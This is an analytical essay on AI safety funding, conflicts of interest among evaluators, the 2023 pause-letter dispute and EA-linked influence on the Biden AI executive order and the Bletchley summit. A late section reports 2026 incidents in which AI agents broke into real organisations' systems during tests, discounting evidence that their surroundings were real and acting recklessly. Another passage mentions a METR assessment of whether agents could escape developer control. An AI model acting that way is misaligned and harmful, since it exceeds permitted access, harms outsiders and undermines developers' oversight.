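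Roughly half of the projected money belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, which Berger doesn't expect to defer to Coefficient Giving. He thinks some of the other donors may listen to it sometimes and others may not listen at all.

### How the conflict could work

Imagine an evaluator with evidence that a new Claude model is dangerous. Publishing it could lower Anthropic's share price, and with it the budgets of the evaluator's donors. Nobody has to threaten the evaluator, because its staff can work this out for themselves. Every $1 fall in the share price takes about $850 million off the value of the Public Benefit Fund alone. A fall of just over $2 would cost it as much as the whole AI safety field expects to receive in 2026. (Anthropic hasn't said that this particular fund will support safety groups.)

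Stan (2026) argues in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of AI is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". Her example is Redwood Research, an AI safety group that received $36 million from Coefficient Giving in November 2025. OpenAI brought in Redwood to help analyse how OpenAI's AI agents had hacked the developer platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

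That case points to a second possible bias, since a donor with a stake in Anthropic might enjoy seeing a rival criticised. OpenAI chose Redwood anyway, so it presumably didn't expect unfair treatment. Berger says Coefficient Giving is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and has less of a personal stake in the companies' quarrels than the companies do.

Money can also influence which groups exist. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports a prediction from EA's online forum that donors inside the industry will hesitate to "bite the hand that feeds them". They might fund research that makes Anthropic look responsible, but not groups that want it to stop. Holly Elmore, who runs the protest group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her because it serves Anthropic's interests.

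The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 grants are evidence against the simplest version of this charge. Tallinn and Moskovitz both gave money to PauseAI Global (a separate group from Elmore's), which wants to halt the development of systems like Claude. An investor thinking only of his shares wouldn't have done that. But Moskovitz's gift was under 2% of what he gave in that round, and Coefficient Giving's far larger grant to Resolution is for research that doesn't require any company to slow down. Someone who sincerely thinks alignment research is the best use of money would make the same choice as someone protecting an investment, so the grants alone don't show which motive the donors had.

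Anthropic's founders and employees have a more direct conflict of interest than Tallinn or Moskovitz, because they are responsible for the products under review. Anthropic's safety policy recommends that AI companies commission outside reviews from bodies with no financial interest in Anthropic. Karnofsky, who led work on the policy's latest version, has acknowledged that Anthropic's employees could become a major source of donations for those reviewers.

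### METR's money

METR is a nonprofit that measures how well AI systems can work on their own and assesses companies' claims about safety. It began as a team within the Alignment Research Center, a Future Fund grantee. Its first large institutional funding came in 2024 through the Audacious Project, an initiative housed at the conference organisation TED. METR announced the funding in *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024).

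METR's other supporters, listed on its website, include the Packard Foundation, the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, Britain's AI Security Institute, Longview Philanthropy, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and donors acting on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommendations. Coefficient Giving is not on the list. METR says it cannot accept donations from employees of leading AI companies or donations made at their direction, including those from an employee's donor-advised fund.

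METR takes no money from Anthropic's staff, but some of its supporters have links to Anthropic's shares. Tallinn has long been the main donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Eric Schmidt invested in Anthropic's first round, and Jane Street bought some of FTX's stake. METR's list of supporters gives no amounts, so outsiders can't calculate how much of its funding comes from them. Avoiding such links entirely will get harder now that any foundation with an ordinary share portfolio can own Anthropic shares.

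METR doesn't take payment from AI companies for its evaluations either, according to its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, although companies have given it free access to models and computing credits. She says METR has to compete with those companies for staff, so turning down their employees' donations is expensive. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, does accept money from large AI companies, including Google, and built a mathematics benchmark with OpenAI. The Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had no published policy on donations from AI companies' employees when Transformer looked into it in early 2026.

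METR has published results that must have been unwelcome to Anthropic. In a 2025 randomised trial, 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 real tasks, with AI tools allowed on about half of them. They mostly used Claude models. They took 19% longer with AI, but believed it had made them about 20% faster. AI tools have improved a great deal since then, but at the time the result was bad publicity for Anthropic, whose main customers included programmers. The trial is weaker evidence about how METR would handle a finding that could stop Anthropic from releasing a model.

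Evaluators' reliance on AI companies for access may be a bigger problem than donations from shareholders. METR's *Why donate?* describes an assessment of whether AI agents inside leading companies could escape their developers' control. METR needed the cooperation of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which all took part. A company that dislikes the next report can stop cooperating, even if METR has never accepted money from the company's shareholders. A law requiring companies to admit evaluators would solve that problem, unlike stricter rules about donations.

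Disclosure is the easiest remedy. Transformer and Asterisk both tell readers that Coefficient Giving funds them. This is useful because much of the public discussion of this conflict of interest appears in publications that have a similar one.

### Where the new money may go

One possible use that Anthropic has named for its Public Benefit Fund, the labour market, concerns people affected by AI now. Olson's *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (2026) reports that the company has already committed $200 million to studying and addressing AI's effects on jobs, and quotes it as saying that "bolder approaches may be needed". The fund could give money to nonprofits or directly to particular groups of people. This focus on jobs is a notable change from Karnofsky's priorities in 2016.

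Some smaller programmes also deal with AI's present effects. Anthropic is offering $5 million for independent research on how AI affects users' wellbeing. Its $150 million Claude Corps places early-career workers at nonprofits to help the organisations use AI. At least 400 hosts will each get $10,000 and free Claude credits, according to Fortune (2026). The credits may be useful, but they also introduce the hosts to Anthropic's product, and the programme isn't designed to investigate what Claude gets wrong.

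None of these announcements includes money for work on discrimination or false output, and employees' early gifts don't suggest that such money is coming. Fore reports in *AI workers just got together and donated $40 million* (2026) that AI workers and others gave that sum to help farmed animals after a technology podcast discussed factory farming. That is more than 200 times what Tallinn gave Angelina Wang's laboratory in 2025 for work on fairness. Transformer expects much of the coming money to go to safety evaluations, alignment research, political campaigns and GiveWell's charities.

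Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher and a severe critic of EA, would prefer Anthropic's employees to spend their money on improving their own industry, because they understand it. This is a good argument for funding work on present-day harms. An engineer who has spent years training language models can judge a proposal for reducing hallucination better than one for distributing malaria medicine. But if a group that tests Claude for racial bias accepted that engineer's donation, it would have the same conflict of interest as METR.

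Most of this money wasn't available to charities before, so spending it on AI safety wouldn't reduce existing budgets for research on bias. But competition for staff could get worse if safety groups use the money to raise salaries. If Berger's projection is right, 1% of the new giving would be $400 million a year, as much as Coefficient Giving's public AI safety grants in 2025. Anthropic says it will publish more in the coming months about how it will govern the Public Benefit Fund. It hasn't said who will choose the recipients, or whether groups that criticise its products can apply.

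## The 2023 pause letter and its critics

The argument over whether existential risk distracts from present-day harms reached a wide audience in spring 2023. The Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause in AI training, and some of the researchers it cited objected.

### What the letter asked for

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter called for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose one if the laboratories didn't agree quickly. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, and outside auditors would check that companies followed them. Companies could keep selling their existing systems.

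For the longer term, the letter also called on governments to set up AI regulators, track the most capable systems and the computing power behind them, establish liability for harm caused by AI, and fund technical safety research. It also called for watermarks to help people tell real media from synthetic media.

Two of the four dangers in the letter were already familiar in 2023: machines that flood the public with "propaganda and untruth", and the automation of jobs. The other two were the loss of control of civilisation and nonhuman minds that might replace people. The signatories also wanted researchers to make existing systems more accurate, which would mean fewer hallucinations. The letter didn't mention discrimination, privacy or the people who label and filter data for AI companies.

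By 5 May, 27,565 people had signed, including Bengio, Tallinn and Elon Musk, but the pause never happened. Some signatories were better known for concerns other than extinction, among them the economist Daron Acemoglu and Marc Rotenberg, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy.

### The reply from the "Stochastic Parrots" authors

The first work in the letter's notes is "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper about the risks of large language models. One of its authors, Timnit Gebru, lost her job as co-lead of Google's ethical AI team after she refused to take her name off the paper, according to TIME. Gebru says Google fired her, while Google says she resigned. She later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR).

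On 31 March, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* that they agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, including watermarks, which they had proposed in 2021. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed those recommendations. They said the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms from AI, and listed three: worker exploitation and data theft, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands.

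Timnit Gebru, Emily M. Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell replied that the pause letter addressed none of the ongoing harms from AI systems, including worker exploitation, data theft and the spread of synthetic media. They were right that the letter left out the workers and the data, but it did respond to synthetic media by calling for watermarks.

They also thought phrases like "powerful digital minds" were harmful in themselves. In their view, people who imagine a mind behind ChatGPT trust its answers too much and blame the machine for mistakes when they should blame the company that built it. A lawyer who thinks of a chatbot as a clever colleague, for example, may not look up the cases it cites. If they are right, talk of superintelligence makes hallucination more damaging even if it doesn't lead donors or newspapers to neglect present-day harms. The statement offers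 no new evidence for this claim, but researchers could test it.

Margaret Mitchell, another author, told Reuters that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*).

The Future of Life Institute published its answer, *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the same day. It listed discrimination, which the letter had left out, among the harms that concerned it, along with bias, misinformation, environmental damage and effects on workers. The institute called these and the dangers of more powerful AI "not mutually exclusive challenges", and said it had supported the European Union's AI Act and American action against misleading claims about AI.

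The two sides' demands conflict less than their tone suggests:

| Measure | Pause letter | Gebru and colleagues' reply |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarks or other labels for synthetic media | Yes | Yes |
| Making companies answer for harm | Yes | Yes |
| Outside audits | Yes | – |
| Disclosure of training data and model design | – | Yes |
| An end to exploitative labour practices | – | Yes |
| Tracking of computing power | Yes | – |
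| Public money for technical safety research | Yes | – |
| Six-month pause | Yes | – |

Only the first two measures appear in both columns, but a single law could include all eight. Some people conclude that the two camps need much the same regulation. Brauner and Chan argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (Time, August 2023) that dealing with AI's current problems could help prevent extinction. Liability, for example, gives a company a reason to prevent its model from inventing court cases and from helping someone build a weapon.

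The overlap shrinks when a regulator has to enforce the law. If it has 20 inspectors and sends some to monitor large training runs, fewer are left to examine hiring tools. Tracking computing power also doesn't help job applicants whom those tools have rejected.

### The extinction statement and *Nature*

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, along with more than 350 other researchers, executives and professionals (Goudarzi, 2023).

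The sentence mentions no present-day harm. In its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), which far fewer people will have read, the Center for AI Safety did call it crucial to address the harm people were already feeling, and its director, Dan Hendrycks, mentioned misinformation.

*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), a reply published the next day, argued that a global priority has to be urgent as well as important. It cited as urgent the continuing spread of COVID-19, the imminent threat of nuclear war created by Russia's war in Ukraine, and climate change, which had very likely begun. It also argued that if the signatories thought existing AI systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the company heads among them should shut down their data centres at once.

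This leaves out a third possibility, that a danger ten years away is urgent now because preventing it will take ten years. Hendrycks made a similar point when he said that most people hadn't thought about pandemics before COVID-19.

In June the journal *Nature* ran an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". It concluded that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". The philosopher Huw Price and the historian Matthew Connelly thought this was irresponsible for such an influential journal. Both had an interest in the matter, since Price had signed the pause letter and both men have helped run the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which Tallinn co-founded.

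Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, started from the safety engineering rule that the worse a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Hospitals follow this rule when they run heart tests on many healthy people with mild chest pain to avoid sending home one patient with a serious heart problem. NASA broke it in 1986. Its managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing a space shuttle, while engineers put the chance at about 1 in 100. Managers overruled engineers who warned that cold weather could make the seals on the Challenger's booster rockets fail, and seven people died.

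For AI, Price and Connelly suggested commercial aviation as a comparison. About 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year come to

$$\frac{3}{100{,}000 \times 365} \approx \frac{1}{12{,}000{,}000},$$

which they rounded to 1 in 10 million. They called this a crude upper limit on an acceptable risk of extinction. To dismiss the danger by that standard, *Nature*'s editors would have to be 99.99999% sure that they were right, and they had gathered no body of experts who could make them so.

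The aviation figure is a risk per flight, however, and it isn't clear what the equivalent of a flight is in AI. It could be one training run, one year or the whole history of the technology, and the limit is much stricter if it covers the whole history than if it covers one training run. The rule also doesn't determine how much to spend. Someone could accept it, pay a few dozen people to watch for signs of catastrophe and give the rest of the money to research on bias. The rule is a good reply to the advice to stop talking about existential risk, but not to the claim that existential risk gets too much money.

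Price and Connelly also thought it absurd to assume that people can't worry about two things at once. People can, but a ministry with a handful of AI specialists is less able to work on both.

### The critics' wider case

Gebru had already criticised effective altruism in a 2022 essay for Wired. We Count's catalogue entry, *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of "AI Safety"*, summarises the essay as an analysis of how the movement shaped AI research and created a race to develop harmful systems. This is a more serious charge than crowding out, because it implies that EA donors are paying for present-day harms.

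She explained what she meant in a 2023 conversation with the philosopher Émile Torres, published by Truthdig as *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*. She said that ten years earlier, people who worried about superintelligence were on the fringe and she could avoid them. Since then they had come to the forefront of AI funding, and she felt they were "preventing me from doing my job". Her main example was Anthropic, which had received hundreds of millions of dollars from donors linked to EA, most of it from Bankman-Fried.

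She was right about the money from FTX, and Open Philanthropy had also funded OpenAI. If this money made AI companies grow faster, it added to whatever harm their products do. Other investors might have supplied the same amounts, as Tallinn believes about his own investment, though he has an obvious interest in believing it. The charge applies to money for companies that build AI, and has little bearing on grants to METR or to a laboratory like LawZero that tries to make other companies' systems safer.

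Gebru also cited Hinton as an example of someone dismissing present-day harms. She said that when CNN asked him about her concerns, he called them minuscule compared with his. Torres, a former longtermist, explained how someone could reach that view. By one estimate, $10^{58}$ people could live in the future, and the roughly 1.3 billion people who live in severe poverty today are a tiny fraction of that number.

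In 2024 Gebru and Torres published a paper about what they call TESCREAL, an acronym for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They argue that these movements drive the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost anything a person can, and descend from early twentieth-century eugenics. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* says that racist and sexist attitudes from that time remain widespread among people trying to build AGI, and that these people use the language of safety to evade accountability.

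In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, the writer Ozy Brennan criticises the paper and asks whether the label is informative. The label is imprecise for studying donors. According to Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, the people it covers include Tallinn, Moskovitz, Altman and the investor Marc Andreessen. Tallinn pays protesters who want to halt the most powerful AI systems, while Andreessen wrote a manifesto for building technology faster. A movement's origins can explain why its members worry about AI without showing whether they are right.

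The paper's better argument doesn't depend on the history. Engineers can test a bridge or a medical device because they know what it is for. Nobody can write a complete set of tests for a system that is supposed to do everything, so Gebru and Torres conclude that such a system can't be safe and that researchers should build tools with a clear and limited purpose. Many AI safety researchers would agree at least that a complete set of tests is impossible.

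Emily Bender, who co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots", and Alex Hanna doubt that the dangerous machines will ever exist. Their Scientific American article *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* called wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography the real threat of AI. They expanded the argument in their 2025 book *The AI Con*. In *Forget the AI boosters and doomers, and focus on the "current harms"*, Wink (2026) summarizes their view that people who expect AI to bring abundance and people who expect catastrophe both overestimate the technology.

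Joy Buolamwini, a computer scientist known for her work on bias in face recognition, was asked about existential risk, or "x-risk". She said the x-risk that concerned her was being "excoded", her word for being harmed by AI systems. She then mentioned lethal autonomous weapons, a concern she shares with the Future of Life Institute, which wants governments to restrict them by treaty.

### The argument in four premises

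Put together, the critics' texts contain an argument like this:

1. The money, researchers, attention and official time available for dealing with AI's risks are limited.
2. Existential risk takes a share of them.
3. Without the concern about existential risk, much of that share would go to present-day harms.
4. Present-day harms have a stronger claim to it.

If all four are true, people who fund and publicise existential risk are taking resources from a more deserving cause, and they should stop or at least do less.

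The third premise is that concern about existential risk crowds out work on present harms, and the critics mostly assert this without showing it. For example, the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, a press release about a paper by academic ethicists, says that predictions of distant disaster draw attention away from AI's present risks. Michele Loi, writing with Müller and Spielkamp for AlgorithmWatch, cites $336 million that Open Philanthropy had directed to AI safety, and job advertisements at Anthropic and OpenAI from August 2025 that seemed to favour research on speculative dangers. This is evidence that existential risk receives a share of funding and hiring, but it doesn't show what the donor or the companies would otherwise have done with the money. Open Philanthropy would most likely have spent it on global health.

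The fourth premise is about priorities, and people can disagree about it whatever they think of crowding out. Someone might accept that safety research takes money from research on bias and approve because extinction would be so much worse, while someone else might think bias research deserves the money more but doubt that it would ever receive it.

AlgorithmWatch defends the fourth premise by criticizing how longtermists weigh harms. It argues that when they multiply even a 1% chance of affecting the future by a nearly infinite number of future people, the result outweighs any harm to people alive now. Loi and colleagues reply that human dignity isn't a quantity that larger numbers can outweigh, and that no benefit elsewhere can make up for violating someone's basic rights. They conclude that the two perspectives will stay at odds as long as longtermists use this method, because it is designed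 to override all other considerations.

The critics are right about what the method implies if someone follows it all the way, but the largest EA donor, Coefficient Giving, does not. It has promised about as much for global health in 2026 as it expects to spend on AI safety, and a funder that let future generations override everything else would have no reason to do that. The point about rights also applies better to governments and employers than to donors. An employer who uses a biased hiring tool may violate an applicant's rights, and a government that allows it may fail in its duty to protect her. A donor who funds alignment research instead of an audit of the tool has passed up a chance to help her, as has everyone else who gives to another cause.

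### Present-day harms as a path to catastrophe

Some researchers reject the choice in the fourth premise because they think present-day harms could cause an existential catastrophe. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher who signed the May 2023 statement, distinguishes two ways AI could cause such a catastrophe. In the "decisive" version, a very powerful AI system takes over or kills everyone fairly suddenly. In the "accumulative" version, smaller harms such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption build up and interact for years, weakening institutions until a shock that society would otherwise have survived causes a permanent collapse.

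To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there is a 10% chance of a severe global crisis in the next decade, and a 1% chance that a society with healthy institutions would never recover from it. The risk of permanent collapse is then 0.1%. If years of deepfakes and failing public trust raise the chance of never recovering to 5%, the risk becomes 0.5%. Preventing that damage would reduce existential risk by 0.4 percentage points, or 4,000 in a million. At the $10,000 per life used earlier, Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution needs to reduce existential risk by only two in a million to match global health. A programme against disinformation would do as well if it prevented one two-thousandth of the damage.

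AlgorithmWatch describes a similar path, in which human rights violations erode democracy and leave a society unable to cooperate against existential threats. Loi and colleagues think this path is about as plausible as a disaster caused by misaligned AI, and complain that longtermists give it far less attention, perhaps because long causal chains are hard to model. They admit that showing such a bias would take empirical research.

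Noema's essay reaches a similar practical conclusion from the opposite starting point. It describes extinction by a rogue AI as extremely unlikely. A system would have to get past many obstacles first, and the essay argues that researchers can reduce the danger at those points by working on concrete, pressing problems, without making extinction a global priority.

If Kasirzadeh is right, a donor who cares only about existential risk should still fund some work on present-day harms. Almost 10% of the money in Tallinn's 2025 round went to groups that work on both existential risk and present-day harms. But such a donor would choose the harms that might bring down a society. Deepfakes in an election would probably qualify, and a hiring tool that rejects too many Asian applicants might not, however unfair it is. Many critics want to act because of the unfairness, so this argument would justify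 some of the funding they want, but for a different reason.

### Does talk of extinction help AI companies?

Many critics also say that talk of extinction benefits the companies that build AI. This could be true even if research on bias lost no funding or press coverage.

Part of the benefit is advertising, since warning that a product might end the world implies that it is impressive. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* describes today's language models as "examples of brilliant marketing" for the idea that AGI is close. It also points out that OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft defined AGI as AI that can make $100 billion in profits.

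It also suits AI companies that the danger is far away. Loi and colleagues argue that the risk longtermists focus on doesn't threaten anyone's business, because profits are safe if AI stays under control and won't matter if it doesn't, since no one will survive. Companies can also point to their safety research as proof that they are responsible. Gebru adds that OpenAI told the US Congress that AI needed regulation, then said it might have to leave the European Union when the EU regulated AI.

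The pause letter would have set the leading laboratories back at least six months. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic didn't sign it, and Altman complained that it lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. All three signed the May statement on extinction risk, which didn't require them to do anything. Their choices would fit a desire for publicity without having to slow their work, though an executive who sincerely feared extinction might also have thought the pause was badly designed. Musk signed the pause letter and launched his own AI company, xAI, a few months later.

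However, a company can profit from a warning that is true. Chief executives' motives are a good reason to discount what they say, but Hinton gave up his job at Google to speak about the same danger. Price and Connelly add that people whose interests are at stake often attack the character of those who raise an alarm, and they advise ignoring such attacks unless the attacks bear on whether the warning is credible. Attacks on the character of an academic with no shares in an AI company usually don't bear on whether the warning is credible.

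### What changed in 2026

In 2023, Gebru and her co-authors could describe loss of control over AI as a hypothetical risk. In 2026, AI agents broke into real organisations' computer systems during tests. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta acknowledged cases involving their own models. Anthropic concluded that its models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

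This kind of failure is no longer speculative. AI systems have gone beyond what their developers intended and harmed outsiders who had nothing to do with the tests. These incidents also make it harder to argue, as Bender and Hanna do, that fear of AI depends on exaggerating what it can do. A break-in is still far less serious than human extinction, and people who agree about what happened can disagree about how likely extinction is.

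The incidents also make the two kinds of harm harder to separate, because loss of control is a present-day harm to an organisation whose systems an AI agent has entered. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made one of the attacks foreseeable. The case is a problem for AlgorithmWatch's argument about profits, because a company can evidently lose control of an AI system for a short time, survive, and end up in court. It also fits the 2023 "Stochastic Parrots" statement, which called for the law to hold companies responsible for what their machines do.

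Evidence of harm to ordinary users grew in the same year. Eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, after Florida filed a similar suit in June, Tech Policy Press reported. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and in some cases assisted suicide or failed to discourage it. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for younger users. The courts have yet to rule on the allegations, but the alleged harms are to identifiable people, which is much of what the critics mean when they say that present-day harms have the stronger claim.

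In March 2026 Florida's governor directed state agencies to work with the Future of Life Institute on training for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm from AI companion apps. The institute is among the groups that critics accuse of ignoring present-day harms.

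## Washington and Bletchley Park: influence on government

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI policy staff in Washington. Critics feared that they would draw Congress towards long-term risks and away from rules that would bind tech companies sooner. At the end of that month President Joe Biden signed a broad executive order on AI, and two days later the British government opened its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. If EA money pushed present-day harms off government agendas, the order and the summit are the most likely places to find evidence of it.

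### The Horizon fellows

The programme behind the Politico story is now the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that prepares people with technical knowledge for policy jobs. Its director, Remco Zwetsloot, explained how it works in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Fellows train part-time for about ten weeks, then look for a congressional office, agency or think tank willing to host them. Horizon funds them there for a year or two, and most earned $105,000 a year in 2023. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits pay people who work in government.

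The fellows worked in important offices. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was running Congress's inquiry into AI, and his three main partners on the subject, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a fellow (Lazzaro, 2023, *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*). Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was planning a licensing system for AI, had a fellow who had come straight from OpenAI. Others worked at the Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security, and for two committees that were helping to develop AI rules.

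Open Philanthropy recommended $2,869,940 for the 2022 fellows, before Horizon was a separate organisation, according to Good Ventures' *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)*. Good Ventures gave Horizon $11,837,990 in 2023, according to the tax filings in Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. In 2024 Horizon received $7.5 million through the National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million through Vanguard Charitable. Both organisations host donor-advised funds, so outsiders can't tell who gave that money.

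Zwetsloot said he had run the project independently of Open Philanthropy from the beginning, and that Horizon takes no policy positions and turns down donors who want particular policy outcomes. Fellows and their hosts decide what to work on. He gave auditing AI tools for equity as one example, which is the sort of work the critics thought Congress would neglect.

His rules don't fully answer the critics, because a donor doesn't need to instruct anyone if the programme attracts people who already share the donor's concerns. Open Philanthropy set up the fellowship for AI and biosecurity, two subjects it connects with global catastrophe. But some fellows have published essays criticising apocalyptic arguments about AI, the Washington Examiner reported in *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. The newspaper counted nine placements in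 Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. The policy it linked most closely to fellows was export controls on advanced chips. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told the newspaper that placing such staff in Congress was a conflict of interest.

A fellow also adds to a senator's staff without requiring the senator to dismiss the lawyer who works on civil rights, so any crowding out would have to come through the senator's own time. Horizon is also small. It spent $2.66 million in its first year as an independent organisation, while Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, about 26 times as much. A fellow who works in the office and drafts memos may have more influence per dollar than a lobbyist who has to ask for a meeting, but probably not 26 times more.

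### RAND and the executive order

Open Philanthropy's grants to RAND were larger. It gave RAND $5.5 million in April 2023 for a technology policy training programme and a research fund, and its *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records another $10.5 million that October. Later gifts include $2.5 million in April 2024, listed in Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research (2024)*, $6 million for RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center, and the $2.5 million of May 2025. The five gifts total $27 million, all for RAND's president, Jason Matheny, to spend at his discretion.

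Matheny told colleagues at an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had informed "a key executive action" that the White House was about to take. In December, Politico reported that RAND staff had given the White House substantial written drafts and had been especially involved in section 4 of the executive order, which covers safety and security. A RAND spokesperson described the contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions. Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, raised these reports in a 2024 letter to Matheny and added that the order contained all six recommendations a RAND official had made to senators in September 2023.

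Matheny's account makes it hard to doubt that RAND influenced the order, though matching recommendations can't prove who wrote what, since others were proposing similar things. The October gift probably came too late to pay for much of the drafting, but the April gift could have helped. Open Philanthropy made both gifts to Matheny, whose views on AI it already knew and liked.

RAND's role also worried people whose politics were far from Cruz's. The Daily Beast reported that some RAND employees accused its leaders of pushing an effective altruist agenda. According to DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND’s influence on AI safety body* (2023), the House science committee wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which was responsible for testing standards under the order, with concerns about how research from groups like RAND might influence its work.

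Matheny also had influence inside the White House, where he worked from March 2021 to June 2022. He hired Benjamin Buchanan from the Georgetown centre he had founded, which Open Philanthropy had funded almost entirely, with $97 million between 2019 and 2021. Buchanan later helped design the restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. These details come from documents in the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, but the government reimbursed it every month, so EA donors did not pay for his work in the White House. Buchanan told the newspaper that he had complied with all ethics rules and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. He also pointed out that President Donald Trump has hired AI experts under the same law that was used to hire him.

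### What the order required

EA-funded advisers helped to write the order, so its text is a fair test of whether their influence came at the expense of present-day harms. These were its main provisions on each subject:

| Subject | Provisions |
|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Companies had to report when they trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations, and share the results of safety tests. Agencies had to write testing standards and set up screening for orders of synthetic DNA. |
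| Bias and civil rights | Agencies had to issue guidance on tenant screening and on hiring by federal contractors. The attorney general had to report on AI in sentencing, parole and policing. |
| Fraud and deception | Officials had to study ways of labelling AI-generated content. The order encouraged independent regulators to protect consumers from fraud and to act against AI robocalls. |
| Labour | The Labor Department had to examine support for displaced workers and publish good practice for employers on pay, job quality and the monitoring of staff. |

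The order was the longest ever written, according to a Brookings Institution finding cited by Pirate Wires. Whole sections dealt with workers, civil rights, consumers and privacy. In October 2022, before ChatGPT was released, Biden's staff had published a blueprint for an AI bill of rights that included protection from algorithmic discrimination. The order kept this agenda a year later and added safety provisions to it.

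The critics could fairly answer that the two halves of Biden's order had different legal force. He used the Defense Production Act, a law written for national emergencies, to make companies report on their most powerful models. On bias and fraud, he mostly asked agencies for guidance and reports, and could only encourage independent regulators to act. But part of the reason is that discrimination in hiring and housing was already illegal, with or without AI, and agencies could enforce those laws immediately. The reporting rule also did little at first. By outside estimates, OpenAI trained GPT-4 with about $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations, a fifth of the threshold for reporting.

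### The Bletchley summit

The British programme was much narrower. Four roundtables on the first day dealt with the risks of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Three covered themes from the debate about existential risk: misuse, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks; unpredictable leaps in capability; and loss of control. Only the fourth, on the integration of AI into society, covered bias, along with elections, crime, online safety and global inequality.

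The government said it didn't mean to play down misinformation, discrimination or job losses. It thought existing international bodies and each country's own laws were better suited to deal with them. It also kept the summit small. Verdict reported that Matt Clifford, one of the organisers, said only 100 people could come because of the size of the venue.

More than 100 civil society organisations objected to the Bletchley Park summit in an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. The Trades Union Congress, the Open Rights Group and the campaign group Connected by Data coordinated the letter. In Connected by Data's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (2023), the signatories complained that the summit had marginalised the communities and workers most affected by AI, while a few corporations tried to shape the rules. UNI Global Union, one of the signatories,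 quoted the letter as calling the event "overly focused on speculation about the remote 'existential risks'" of systems built by the same corporations.

Critics of the Bletchley summit were right that a session on loss of control takes the place of one on hiring tools, because a summit has a fixed number of hours and seats. EA-linked groups were also close to the organisers. The taskforce that led to Britain's AI Safety Institute had named the Center for AI Safety and the team that became METR among its partners.

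Sunak called the summit because of concern about frontier AI. Without that concern, there would probably have been no summit, rather than one about discrimination. The government had set aside £100 million for the taskforce, and that October it offered companies up to £400,000, 250 times less, to develop ways of tackling bias in AI systems. This is good evidence that the government neglected bias. It would be evidence that the taskforce crowded out work on bias only if officials had previously planned to spend more on that work, and there is no sign that they had.

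The United States used the summit to broaden the discussion to include present-day harms. In a speech in London, Vice President Kamala Harris asked whether the threat was not existential for an old man who lost his health insurance because of a faulty algorithm. At Bletchley the next day, she called false information one of the greatest threats to democracy. The declaration that 28 countries and the European Union signed at the summit also listed fairness, bias and privacy among the issues governments needed to address, before turning to possible catastrophic harm.

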